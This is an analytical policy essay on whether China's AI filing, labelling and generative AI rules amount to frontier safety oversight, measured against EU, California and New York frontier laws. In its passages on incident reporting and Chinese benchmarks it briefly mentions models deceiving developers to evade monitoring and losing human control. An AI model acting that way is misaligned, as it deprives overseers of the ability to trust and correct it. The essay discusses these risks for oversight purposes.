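# Whether China's algorithm filing and generative AI rules amount to frontier safety oversight

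## What rules does China apply to AI, and what is the question about them?

China regulates AI through separate rules, most of which apply to one kind of product, and has no general AI law. The rules cover chatbots, synthetic images and video, algorithms that determine what people see online, labels on AI-made content and, since July 2026, AI companions. Companies must assess certain algorithms and public generative AI services for safety and then file them with the internet regulator.

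The question is whether these rules amount to frontier safety oversight, which means binding public supervision of the most capable AI models to prevent catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm is mass-scale harm, chiefly from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. A law would count as frontier safety oversight if it let a regulator block a company's newest model until tests had shown that the model gives no real help with making nerve agents. Much AI regulation, in China and elsewhere, instead covers privacy, fraud, the welfare of children and, in China, political speech. Such rules can be very strict without addressing the risk of catastrophic harm.

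### Why another state might care

The harms at issue cross borders. If a model from abroad can help someone make a pathogen, strict domestic rules do not protect anyone from it, and domestic companies bear costs that their foreign rivals do not. One proposed answer is a club of states that give market or technology access to countries whose AI rules they accept as comparable. This would give outsiders a reason to raise their standards and reduce members' fear of being undercut. Data protection offers a rough precedent, since the European Commission lets personal data flow freely to countries whose privacy protection it judges adequate.

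Such a club depends on its members judging correctly whether another state's rules are comparable, meaning that they protect well enough. Members who judge too leniently will admit models that nobody has checked for the dangers in question, and members who judge too harshly will shut out a country with adequate rules and give it no reason to do more. No club of this kind appears to exist for AI yet. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, noted in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) that the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks placed no new requirements on its signatories, which included China, the United States and the European Union in 2023. He also described a network that national AI safety institutes were then forming to share testing methods and information on new risks. The network did not deal with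 market access.

### The rules in order

The first rules, which took effect on 1 March 2022, covered recommendation algorithms, the software that picks the next video, news story or product for a user. Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, prompted them because its automated feed threatened the Communist Party's ability to choose which stories reached readers, as Sheehan showed in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations* (2024). Other grievances also shaped the rules. A 2020 magazine article caused a public outcry by describing how delivery workers endangered themselves to meet delivery times set by algorithms, and within a year the draft had gained provisions on workers' pay and rest. The rules also created the algorithm registry, to which providers must report any algorithm that can affect public opinion or mobilise people.

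Rules on "deep synthesis", the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, audio and video, took effect on 10 January 2023. Officials introduced them after a wave of face-swap videos made them worry about deepfakes. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, popularised "deep synthesis" as a blander term for the technology, as Sheehan (2023) recounted in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*. Officials signed the rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and soon decided that rules written with deepfakes in mind were inadequate for chatbots.

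ChatGPT prompted China's next rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. An April draft had required training data and output to be "true and accurate", which no developer of language models could guarantee. The final text, reproduced in English in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires only effective measures to increase accuracy. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to that public, which matters a good deal if the concern is what a model can do before its release.

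Labelling rules took effect next, on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. The regulator presented them as a way to end the misuse of generative AI, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The rules followed a run of AI-made rumours. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* gives the example of a story about a celebrity's gambling losses in Macau.

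China's revised Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and includes the law's first article on AI. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes this as embedding AI governance in a fundamental national security law. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) reports that some legislators, local governments and members of the public had asked for a response to AI's rapid spread. The new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, build computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It sets no tests or thresholds for companies, so by itself it changes little for developers, but it may matter more as a legal basis for later rules.

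The latest rules cover human-like interaction services, meaning AI that simulates a personality and keeps up an emotional exchange with its user. They took effect on 15 July 2026. The stated concern was emotional dependency, according to *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026). In an interview, *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), the Chinese governance scholar Xin Yanyan also pointed to suicides that chatbots had encouraged. The final text bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, but it is softer than the draft in other places. The draft required a human to take over in a crisis, whereas the final text requires intervention as necessary and contact with a guardian or emergency contact, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) by Concordia AI, an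 organisation that works on AI safety in China.

None of the recorded triggers is a weapon, a major cyberattack or a loss of human control. That fits the motives Sheehan identified in 2023. He put control over information first, then AI's social and economic effects on people in China, then the wish to lead the world in the technology. He thought prestige as a pioneer of regulation was a bonus for Beijing and hardly a driver.

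The rules' origins are fairly good evidence of what the drafters had in mind and weaker evidence of how officials use the rules now. The registry first covered news feeds and later added deep synthesis and chatbots. Sheehan called it scaffolding for future rules, and nothing in its form ties it to censorship. But its history gives no reason to presume that it already covers catastrophic risk. A claim that it does needs evidence from the tests and the enforcement record.

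### Who writes the rules, and which of them bind

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the filing systems. It drafted the first three sets of rules and issued the labelling and companion rules jointly with other agencies. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) explained that the CAC is one office with two names, one as a state regulator and the other as a Communist Party body directly under the Central Committee. It helped draft the revision of the Cybersecurity Law under its party name, according to the legislative record in NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*.

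The government founded the forerunner of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in 2011. It came out of the propaganda system and had the task of cleaning up online content. In 2022 the CAC's director was still a deputy head of the party's propaganda department. Laws passed after 2011 widened the agency's remit to cybersecurity, data security and privacy, and in 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion. The CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds, so its published reasoning may not be enough to judge the regulator from abroad.

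It is less clear whether the CAC has the skills to regulate frontier models. At early meetings about algorithm filings, its staff reportedly understood little of the technical detail, and company representatives resorted to explaining it with metaphors. The CAC has had several years to learn since those meetings, but in 2023 Sheehan doubted that an agency built around online content would remain the lead regulator once regulation reached frontier research.

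TC260 is the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards and many of its AI standards. Some of its members come from outside government, and it recently set up a working group on AI safety, which Concordia AI has joined. The committee turns broad duties into detailed requirements that can be checked, but it does not impose penalties.

Chinese AI documents differ widely in legal force, which is rarely clear from their English titles. Frontier safety oversight is binding by definition, so a passage about extreme risk can count towards it only if the document is legally binding.

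| Instrument | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The national legislature or its Standing Committee | Binding, with the heaviest penalties | Cybersecurity Law |
| Departmental measure | The CAC and ministries | Binding, but subordinate to laws | Interim Measures |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | State standards authorities | Binding | GB 45438-2025, on labelling methods |
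| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | State standards authorities | Voluntary, unless a rule or a regulator makes it a condition | GB/T 45654-2025, on tests for generative AI services |
| Guidance framework | Expert and standards bodies | Not binding | AI Safety Governance Framework |

A departmental measure gets most of its enforcement power from higher laws. Article 21 of the Interim Measures directs regulators to impose penalties under the Cybersecurity Law and three other laws. Where those laws don't provide a penalty, officials can warn or publicly criticize the provider, order it to correct the violation, and suspend the service if it refuses or the case is serious. The revised Cybersecurity Law, by contrast, raised the top fine for operators of critical infrastructure tenfold, to 10 million yuan (about US$1.43 million), according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026).

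Under China's Standardization Law, companies must follow national standards coded "GB", while the state only encourages them to adopt those coded "GB/T", where the "T" comes from the Chinese word for "recommended". Article 11 of the labelling rules, as translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), requires providers to comply with laws, administrative regulations, departmental rules and mandatory national standards, but doesn't mention recommended ones. However, if a regulator uses a recommended standard to decide whether a service may open to the public, a company that wants to launch has little choice but to meet it.

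The AI Safety Governance Framework is not binding, so a company would not break any rule merely by ignoring it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw it as a technical reference and a possible foundation for later policy. It is therefore useful evidence of what officials and their advisers worry about.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security. English-speaking AI specialists usually use "safety" for harm that an AI system causes and "security" for attacks on the system. In Chinese policy the word also covers "content security", which includes keeping politically sensitive material off a service. Sheehan warned that this broad usage makes it hard to tell the extreme risks discussed internationally from a much wider set of concerns, and he writes "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear.

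Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security." For the legislature's new clause on AI, for instance, one passage of Geopolitechs' English version has "safety risk monitoring," while China Daily's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) has "security risk monitoring." An English reader could easily take these for two different policies.

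Titles are most misleading when they pair "safety" with "assessment" or "requirements", because a foreign official will then picture tests for weapons knowledge or loss of control. Sheehan writes that the evaluations under the first two sets of rules were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights. Researchers at Georgetown University translated the draft national standard for chatbots and similar services as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. According to their introductory note, the draft deals with some cybersecurity problems but is mainly about output the party finds objectionable, from pornography and defamation to criticism of its monopoly on power.

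*Anquan* does not always refer to censorship. The party's decision of July 2024 called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The call appears in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief, while the decision covers AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the drafters had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though he could not tell which ones.

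## How can a foreign judge separate content control from catastrophic-risk safety?

A foreign judge has to check which harm each duty in the rules prevents and whether anyone enforces that duty. ("Judge" here means whoever decides comparability for a club, more likely a panel of officials than a court.) A judge who relied on titles would mistake some content controls for catastrophic-risk safety and some safety rules for content control, because *anquan* refers to censorship in one Chinese document and to biosafety in another.

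States have made similar judgements about food, personal data and shrimp. The law in those areas doesn't directly govern frontier AI safety, but it shows a club how others have decided who has to prove what, how similar two sets of rules must be, and how much actual practice counts alongside the written rules.

### Three precedents

The food precedent is Article 4 of the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, an agreement on protection against disease, pests and contaminants. An importing country must accept an exporting country's different measures as equivalent to its own if the exporting country objectively demonstrates that they achieve the importing country's chosen level of protection. The exporting country must also give reasonable access for inspection and testing.

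Delev and Greaves Siew (2024), in *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, counted only 36 decisions recognizing equivalence since 1995. They attribute the low number to the structure of the duty. An importing country may refuse recognition until the exporting country has proved that its measures are equivalent, and regulators who don't trust each other tend to disagree about what counts as proof.

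An importer can announce a level of protection that its own measures don't reach, and on one reading of WTO case law it may then hold exporters to the announced level. Delev and Greaves Siew think the exporter need only match what the importer's own measures achieve, partly because importers could otherwise set a high target just to keep goods out. A club whose members announced strict goals for frontier models but enforced mild ones would likewise be tempted to use the strict goals to keep out foreign models.

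The WTO could have settled more of this in a dispute over Chinese poultry, in which the United States defended its restrictions as part of an equivalence regime. Regan (2012) complained that the litigation never reached the novel issues, such as how much scientific justification such a measure needs.

For personal data, the leading case is *Schrems* (2015), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the European Commission's approval of Safe Harbour, a scheme for sending data to the United States. The case arose from an Austrian Facebook user's complaint about American surveillance. The court held that a foreign country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not identical. The country may use different means, provided they work in practice. The Commission must examine the country's rules and how they are applied, give reasons for its finding,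 and check periodically that the finding still holds.

Safe Harbour relied on companies to certify themselves. The court did not object to self-certification in itself, but held that it is reliable only where authorities detect and punish violations. The Commission itself had found that a significant number of certified companies did not fully comply. American national security requirements also overrode Safe Harbour's principles, and the Commission had made no finding about any limits on that exception.

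The EU's data protection authorities later turned the case law into a checklist, the Article 29 Working Party's *Adequacy Referential (updated)* (2017). It calls for specific and enforceable provisions, dissuasive penalties, and a supervisor who has adequate staff and takes no instructions. The independence requirement doesn't fully carry over to catastrophic-risk safety. Data protection guards people against the state as well as against companies, so a supervisor under government orders defeats part of the purpose. An official who checks whether a model can help make a nerve agent needs above all to be independent of the developer. The CAC, which is also a party office, would be very unlikely to pass the EU's independence test, but a club would learn little from that about how well the CAC could oversee such risks.

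The shrimp dispute concerned an American ban on imports of shrimp caught in ways that endanger sea turtles. The original ban required exporting countries to adopt essentially the same programme as the United States, which the WTO Appellate Body found too rigid. The United States then agreed to accept programmes "comparable in effectiveness". Malaysia objected that the United States was still setting the standard unilaterally. The Appellate Body rejected this objection in 2001, in *US Shrimp (AB)(21.5)*, because the new test let an exporting country choose a programme suited to its own conditions.

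They required the United States to be even-handed by putting comparable effort and resources into negotiating with each group of exporters. It did not have to reach an agreement, because requiring one would have given every negotiating partner a veto. It could also admit shrimp caught with turtle-excluding devices from countries it had not certified. The AI counterpart would be to admit a model that had passed adequate tests without recognizing its home country's rules.

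"Essentially equivalent" is a stricter standard than "comparable in effectiveness", and a club could reasonably use both. It should apply the stricter standard to the hazards a regime covers, because a gap on biological weapons would let in the models the club exists to keep out. It can apply the looser standard to method, because stopping dangerous models matters more than whether a regulator uses licences, filings or audits.

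### Seven criteria, and three laws to measure them by

Under the precedents, the judge looks at what a regime protects against, what the developer must prove, who checks, and what happens in practice. For frontier AI, the judge can divide these questions into seven criteria: the hazard covered, the event that triggers review, the evidence the developer must supply, the power to stop a release, independent checking, incident reporting and follow-up, and the enforcement record.

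The most obvious benchmarks are the laws of the EU, California and New York. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), but those duties are separate. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

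| Criterion | EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Help with the same weapons; crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised model; loss of control | Close to California's |
| Trigger | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Training above 10²⁶ operations |
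| Evidence | Safety framework and a report on each model, sent to the EU's AI Office | Published framework and a report on each model | Close to California's |
| Power to stop a release | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | None |
| Independent checking | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; Commission can run its own tests | Developer discloses any use of outsiders | Close to California's |
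| Incident reporting | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Civil penalties through the attorney general | Civil penalties through the attorney general |

A regime meets the hazard criterion only if it names the harm precisely enough for someone to test for it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does this well by defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight,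 or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Risk from information that is already public in similar form doesn't count. The definition also seems to exclude cyberattacks in which a hacker closely directs the model.

The trigger for review determines whether it comes early enough. All three laws base theirs on the computing power used in training, which the developer knows before anyone outside can use the model. But a dangerous model trained with little computing power would not be covered, and the California Legislature conceded that models from smaller companies might one day need further legislation. A trigger tied to public launch would miss in-house use. SB 53 partly covers such use by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk it poses, normally every three months.

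The judge should look for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could materially help cause catastrophic harm, and for results that someone outside the company can read. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results by the time they release a model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security matters, but they must keep the full version for five years. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though a developer could apparently comply by stating that none did.

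The EU leaves much of the detail to its Code of Practice, which developers may sign or decline. The Act contains the binding duty, and following the Code is one way to show compliance. China's recommended standard for generative AI services has a similar relationship to the Interim Measures. A judge who dismissed the Chinese standard only because it is voluntary would have to dismiss the Code too.

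The three benchmark laws are weakest on the power to stop a release. None makes a company wait for approval, so none fully adopts affirmative safety, the principle that a developer must show a system is safe before it may proceed. The Commission can act against a model already on the market. New York's legislature first passed a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped it. Amendments in California also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers, according to an analysis for the State Assembly.

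Incident reporting matters because pre-release tests will miss some problems. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer whose weights were stolen might have nothing to report until someone was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without an injury if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly public report with anonymised and aggregated incident information (Mayer Brown, 2025).

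The enforcement record is the hardest criterion for a new law to meet. It requires evidence that officials have found and corrected violations involving the hazards in question. Penalties for other offences are weak evidence, even in large numbers, because a regulator can punish many cases of pornography or fraud without ever having examined a model for weapons knowledge.

### The subtraction test

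When a regime mixes censorship with safety, the judge needs to take one more step before applying the seven criteria. The judge lists every binding duty and asks what each would still prevent if the state had no interest in controlling information. The judge then removes the duties that would prevent nothing and applies the criteria to the rest.

A foreign judge can easily exclude a ban on output that "undermines national unity" and keep a duty to stop a model from explaining how to culture a pathogen. The judge would also keep a duty to label AI-generated images, because labels help people recognise fraud. But labelling fails the hazard criterion, since it does nothing about weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control. Excluding censorship therefore does not show that the remaining duties are frontier safety. Most of them, in China or anywhere else, may be consumer protection.

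Broad headings are harder to classify. A duty to prevent the promotion of terrorism could cover bomb-making instructions or a dissident's essay. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, examined sample test questions that one of the bodies behind China's test standard helped to write. Some of them treat academic research or public artwork as possible terrorism and extremism. The judge therefore has to classify the individual test questions instead of relying on the headings. If the regulator doesn't publish its questions, the judge shouldn't count them as evidence of catastrophic-risk safety.

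A filing system, a bank of test questions and the power to refuse a launch can serve either content control or catastrophic-risk safety, depending on what someone decides to test for. It would be a mistake to dismiss these tools because officials now use them for political content, or to count them as protection against hazards nobody has tested for. They belong on a separate list of tools a regime could use for catastrophic-risk safety if it chose to.

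### Does it matter why a state regulates?

The subtraction test assumes that a politically motivated regime can still contain real safety rules. The China Media Project comes close to rejecting that assumption. It disputes what it sees as a growing belief among Western researchers and developers that Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging. It names Sheehan, his Carnegie colleague Scott Singer, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that China cares about the same safety risks. Its main evidence is the national test standard, which lists 31 risks and puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top.

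The China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and gave only statements about the government's work for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes but added praise for official policy. In the project's view, political control comes first in what China calls AI safety.

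This is good evidence that content control is real and reaches the models, but it isn't evidence about pathogens, because none of the questions concerned them. The order of a list of risks doesn't show whether anyone tests for the items lower down. The China Media Project itself accepts that some of the listed risks match international standards and that dialogue on catastrophic risk is worthwhile.

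It also makes an argument that subtraction doesn't answer. One definition it cites counts AI helping authoritarian governments manipulate information and shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk. Under that definition, content control would be part of the danger, and subtracting it would be too generous. The definition of catastrophic risk used here excludes this. A club could still refuse to admit a state because of censorship, but it should make that a separate human-rights condition so that nobody mistakes the refusal for a finding about dangerous capabilities.

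The opposite view is that only effects count. A model that refuses to help with a nerve agent is equally safe whether its makers were worried about the party or about the weapon. The shrimp ruling, with its test of comparable effectiveness, is closer to this view. But nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. A country without an AI disaster may have good rules, weak models or luck, and in the last two cases the next model could cause one. In *Schrems*, the court stressed that a country must *ensure* protection through its domestic law or international commitments, so a good outcome with no rule behind it wouldn't qualify.

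A third view is that the same regulatory system can serve both content control and catastrophic-risk safety. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, offers some evidence for this. It reports that in February 2026 the China Academy of Information Communications Technology, a state think tank that tests models, added "frontier safety" to a benchmark that already covered content. The addition includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains, which shows that Chinese testers can cover both kinds of risk in one programme. However, the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only a subset of the new benchmark, and the academy belongs to the industry ministry, while the CAC runs the filing system.

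The third view seems closest to right, if the judge credits only hazards that officials actually test. Motive still matters because it helps predict how long the protection will last. A regulator whose superiors care mainly about political content will probably assign its best staff to that, and may give way on weapons tests when a national champion is in a hurry. Safe Harbour had a similar weakness, since its principles gave way whenever the state had a stronger interest. The judge should therefore look for safety duties that officials have upheld even when this set back another goal of the state.

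### Full, partial and conditional recognition

The judge can recognize another state's regime fully, partially or conditionally. Full recognition would treat the regime as equal to the club's own. Partial recognition would cover one hazard, one class of model or one kind of evidence. The precedents allow this, since EU adequacy decisions can cover a single sector and Article 4 of the food agreement provides for agreements on specified measures. Conditional recognition would lapse unless the state met stated terms by a set date.

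How cautious a judge should be depends on how much harm each error would do. Let *p* be the probability that a regime is inadequate, *H* the expected harm from recognising an inadequate regime, and *B* the benefit lost by rejecting an adequate one. Recognition is worthwhile when *pH* is less than (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If *H* is nine times *B*, the judge should recognise the regime only when *p* is below 10%. If *H* is 99 times *B*, the limit falls to 1%. The model is crude, and nobody can measure *H* well for catastrophic risks, but it shows why partial recognition is attractive, since recognising less lowers *H* and so lets the judge accept a higher *p*.

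Conditional recognition lowers *H* only if the club can withdraw it in time. EU law requires a review of each adequacy decision at least every four years, and the Article 29 Working Party advised an early first review of new decisions. Four years would be far too long for frontier models. Withdrawal also works much better for a service that runs on the developer's computers than for open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download, run and alter, because the club cannot recover copies that people have already made.

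Wrongly rejecting a state's rules harms trade and also cuts the club off from information about that state's models. A justified rejection, however, can bring reform. EU judges struck down data arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020. The United States then tightened the safeguards on its intelligence agencies and created a review court for Europeans' complaints, according to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*. A&O Shearman's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) reports that the Commission issued a new approval in 2023, which the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025. The judges who struck down the earlier arrangements had identified the missing safeguards, which probably helped. A club that rejected China's rules with a general complaint about censorship would give Beijing no comparable guidance on what to change.

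### Recognising test results

A narrower option would be to recognise only the regime's test results. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs TC260's new AI safety working group. AI Safety in China reports that, at the group's first meeting on 31 March 2026, he called for stronger international cooperation, such as exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. His suggestion does not appear to have led to an agreement yet.

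To rely on a model's safety test, a foreign regulator would need to know which version the testers examined, how hard they tried to draw out dangerous abilities, whether the safeguards were on, and who paid for the test. Current practice falls short on both sides. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has usually published its results without naming the models, so a foreign regulator couldn't tell which had passed.

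The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes difficulties on the American side also. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing frontier models, works through voluntary arrangements with developers and cannot block a release. In June 2026, officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. An executive order that month set up tests of cyber capabilities against a classified benchmark, which the US could hardly share with China.

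The Asia Society sees a similar gap in both countries between those who can test models and those with authority over them. It suggests that weapons risks may be the easiest place to start, since neither government wants third parties to gain such capabilities. A recognised test result would help with two of the seven criteria, the developer's evidence and independent checking, but it would not settle who could stop a model that failed.

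### The same standard for members

A club that examined China more strictly than its own members would find it much harder to claim that it was judging safety. The WTO's food safety agreement bars arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries in similar conditions, including discrimination in favour of a country's own territory. In the WTO shrimp case, the judges required the United States to make comparable efforts to negotiate with every exporting country. A club should therefore score its own members on the same seven criteria and publish their scores next to China's.

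Some of those scores would be low. In October 2026 California's SB 53 is nine months old, the Commission has had its enforcement powers for about two months, and New York's law has yet to take effect, so none of these regimes has had time to build much of a record on catastrophic risk. SB 53 is also a state law, and the federal order of June 2026 only encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The Asia Society reports that Washington used export-control rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, but that was an emergency order against one product, not a standing system of review.

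The club can treat China and its existing members equally while setting a standard higher than those members meet now. If the members decide that frontier safety requires a power to block releases, they can make that power a condition of membership with a deadline, which would have to apply to California, New York and the EU as well as China. Until they do, the club cannot turn China away solely for lacking such a power, and a Chinese power to block launches should count in China's favour only if officials use it against the hazards the club cares about.

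## What must a company do before it offers a generative AI service in China?

Before a company opens its own chatbot to the public in mainland China, it has to assess the model, file it with the CAC and, in practice, let officials test it. The written rules contain little of this because they reuse a procedure the CAC designed for news feeds and shopping recommendations. Anyone judging the system from abroad therefore has to look at how officials use the procedure, especially for two of the seven criteria, what triggers a review and whether officials can stop a release.

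### The 2022 registry

The procedure began with the rules on recommendation algorithms. Article 24 gives a provider ten working days after its service starts to report its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to make public. Article 27 also requires a security assessment. Both duties apply only to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the China policy newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise inferred from the ten-day deadline that the drafters intended a simple report after launch.

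The public learns very little from these filings. The CAC released the first thirty in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that most consisted of a single page of short answers. The social network Weibo gave a formula for its list of trending searches that an outsider could mostly have guessed. It adds three kinds of popularity together and multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient".

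Regulators see more than that. Under the registry's user manual, providers must name every dataset they trained the model on and its source, state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload the security self-assessment. But Sheehan and Du concluded that officials do not get access to the algorithm or its code. The Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four main documents for an algorithm filing: a letter of commitment, a statement of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm safety, the self-assessment, and the text for publication.

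An algorithm filing is therefore paperwork that the company submits, and officials could not learn from it that a model can help someone make nerve agents unless the company had tested for that and chosen to report it.

### Which services have to file

Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China, so research and in-house use are exempt. The April 2023 draft had no such exemption. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* treats its addition as a sign that officials expected organisations to use generative AI widely and did not want to slow this.

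Article 17 limits the filing duty to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", whose providers must carry out a security assessment and file under the 2022 procedure. The CAC's provisions on security assessments define the phrase to include forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, live streaming, mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one), and any other service that lets the public express opinions or can mobilize people for a particular activity. In *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, 王 and 杨 advise companies to read the phrase broadly, since officials may apply it to any service that provides information to the public. A general chatbot is therefore very unlikely to be exempt.

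This trigger depends on a service's audience, not on how capable the model is. A weak chatbot in a popular shopping app has to file, while a far more capable model that a company supplies to a few laboratories may not have to. The three benchmark laws instead use computing-power thresholds, which are at least a crude measure of capability.

Lawyers disagree about services for business customers because the Measures don't define "the public". Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a law firm's guide for foreign companies, describes two readings. The narrower reading excludes a service from the Measures if it has a fixed list of business customers who use it only internally. The wider reading is that businesses can be part of the public, so the Measures may cover a standard product available to any firm, or one that customers build into their own public products. The guide warns companies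 not to rely on a business-to-business label alone. In 2024, industry insiders told Bit Wise of cases suggesting that officials sometimes demanded the full procedure for products meant only for enterprises.

Whether the rules apply depends on where the users are. A foreign company that serves the Chinese public from abroad has to comply, and Article 20 directs the CAC to have other bodies take technical measures against services that don't. A Chinese company that offers a model only to users abroad doesn't have to comply, because it isn't serving the public in mainland China. Bit Wise thought some companies might launch overseas first while they waited for a result at home. This exemption is a serious gap for a club, because citizens of its member countries could be using a Chinese model before any Chinese official had tested it.

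### Two filings for one model

Article 17 mentions only the 2022 procedure, so under its wording a chatbot provider files in the same way as a news feed operator. But Chinese lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed between April and June 2024 described a "dual registration system" in practice, in which a company first completes the ordinary algorithm filing and then, if its product is open to the public, a separate generative AI filing. They considered the algorithm filing fairly easy and largely a formality, and the generative AI filing much harder because the authorities tested the model themselves.

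Most generative models go through algorithm filing under the deep synthesis rules, whose definition of deep synthesis largely overlaps with generative AI. Those rules place duties on both "service providers" and the companies that give them "technology support", so one model can need two algorithm filings. Baidu filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and website and once for its enterprise products. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) still lists this older filing duty for both kinds of company.

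For the generative AI filing, the company submits an application with five attachments:

- a security self-assessment report
- the model's service agreement
- the rules its staff follow when they label training data
- a list of keywords that the service blocks
- a set of test questions for evaluating the model

The keyword list is the attachment most clearly suited to content control. A national standard now sets out how companies should compile the test questions.

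The company also creates test accounts so that provincial officials can try the model before launch. Some lawyers said the CAC had hired outside agencies to do this testing, though Bit Wise could not find out which. If officials dislike the model's answers, the company fine-tunes it (trains it further to change its behaviour) and officials test it again. This can take several rounds. The CAC has not published what it tests, but every insider Bit Wise spoke to agreed that content security would be central.

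Officials using a test account presumably see the finished service with its filters on. That is enough to check what ordinary users will see, but it is a poor basis for a dangerous-capability evaluation because testers would also need to know what the model can do if someone bypasses the filters.

Companies seem to stay in contact with the regulator after launch. Bit Wise compares this to the CAC's long-standing relationship with content platforms, where officials and companies keep talking about what appears on the service. Such a channel could help with incidents involving weapons or cyberattacks, but nothing in this account suggests that officials use it that way.

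Some of the lawyers thought the company starts the generative AI filing, while others thought the CAC asks for it once the algorithm filing is complete. They also disagreed about whether provincial offices test models or only forward the documents to Beijing, and Bit Wise says this probably differs between provinces. According to the Guangzhou government, the provincial office passes the application to the national CAC, which publishes a number for each service that succeeds.

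### The lighter route for applications

Many companies build a product on somebody else's model instead of training their own. They can usually take a lighter route called registration. *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest announcement of completed filings, reserves this route for applications and functions that directly call a filed model, for instance through an API (an interface through which one program uses another). The administration's local offices handle registration.

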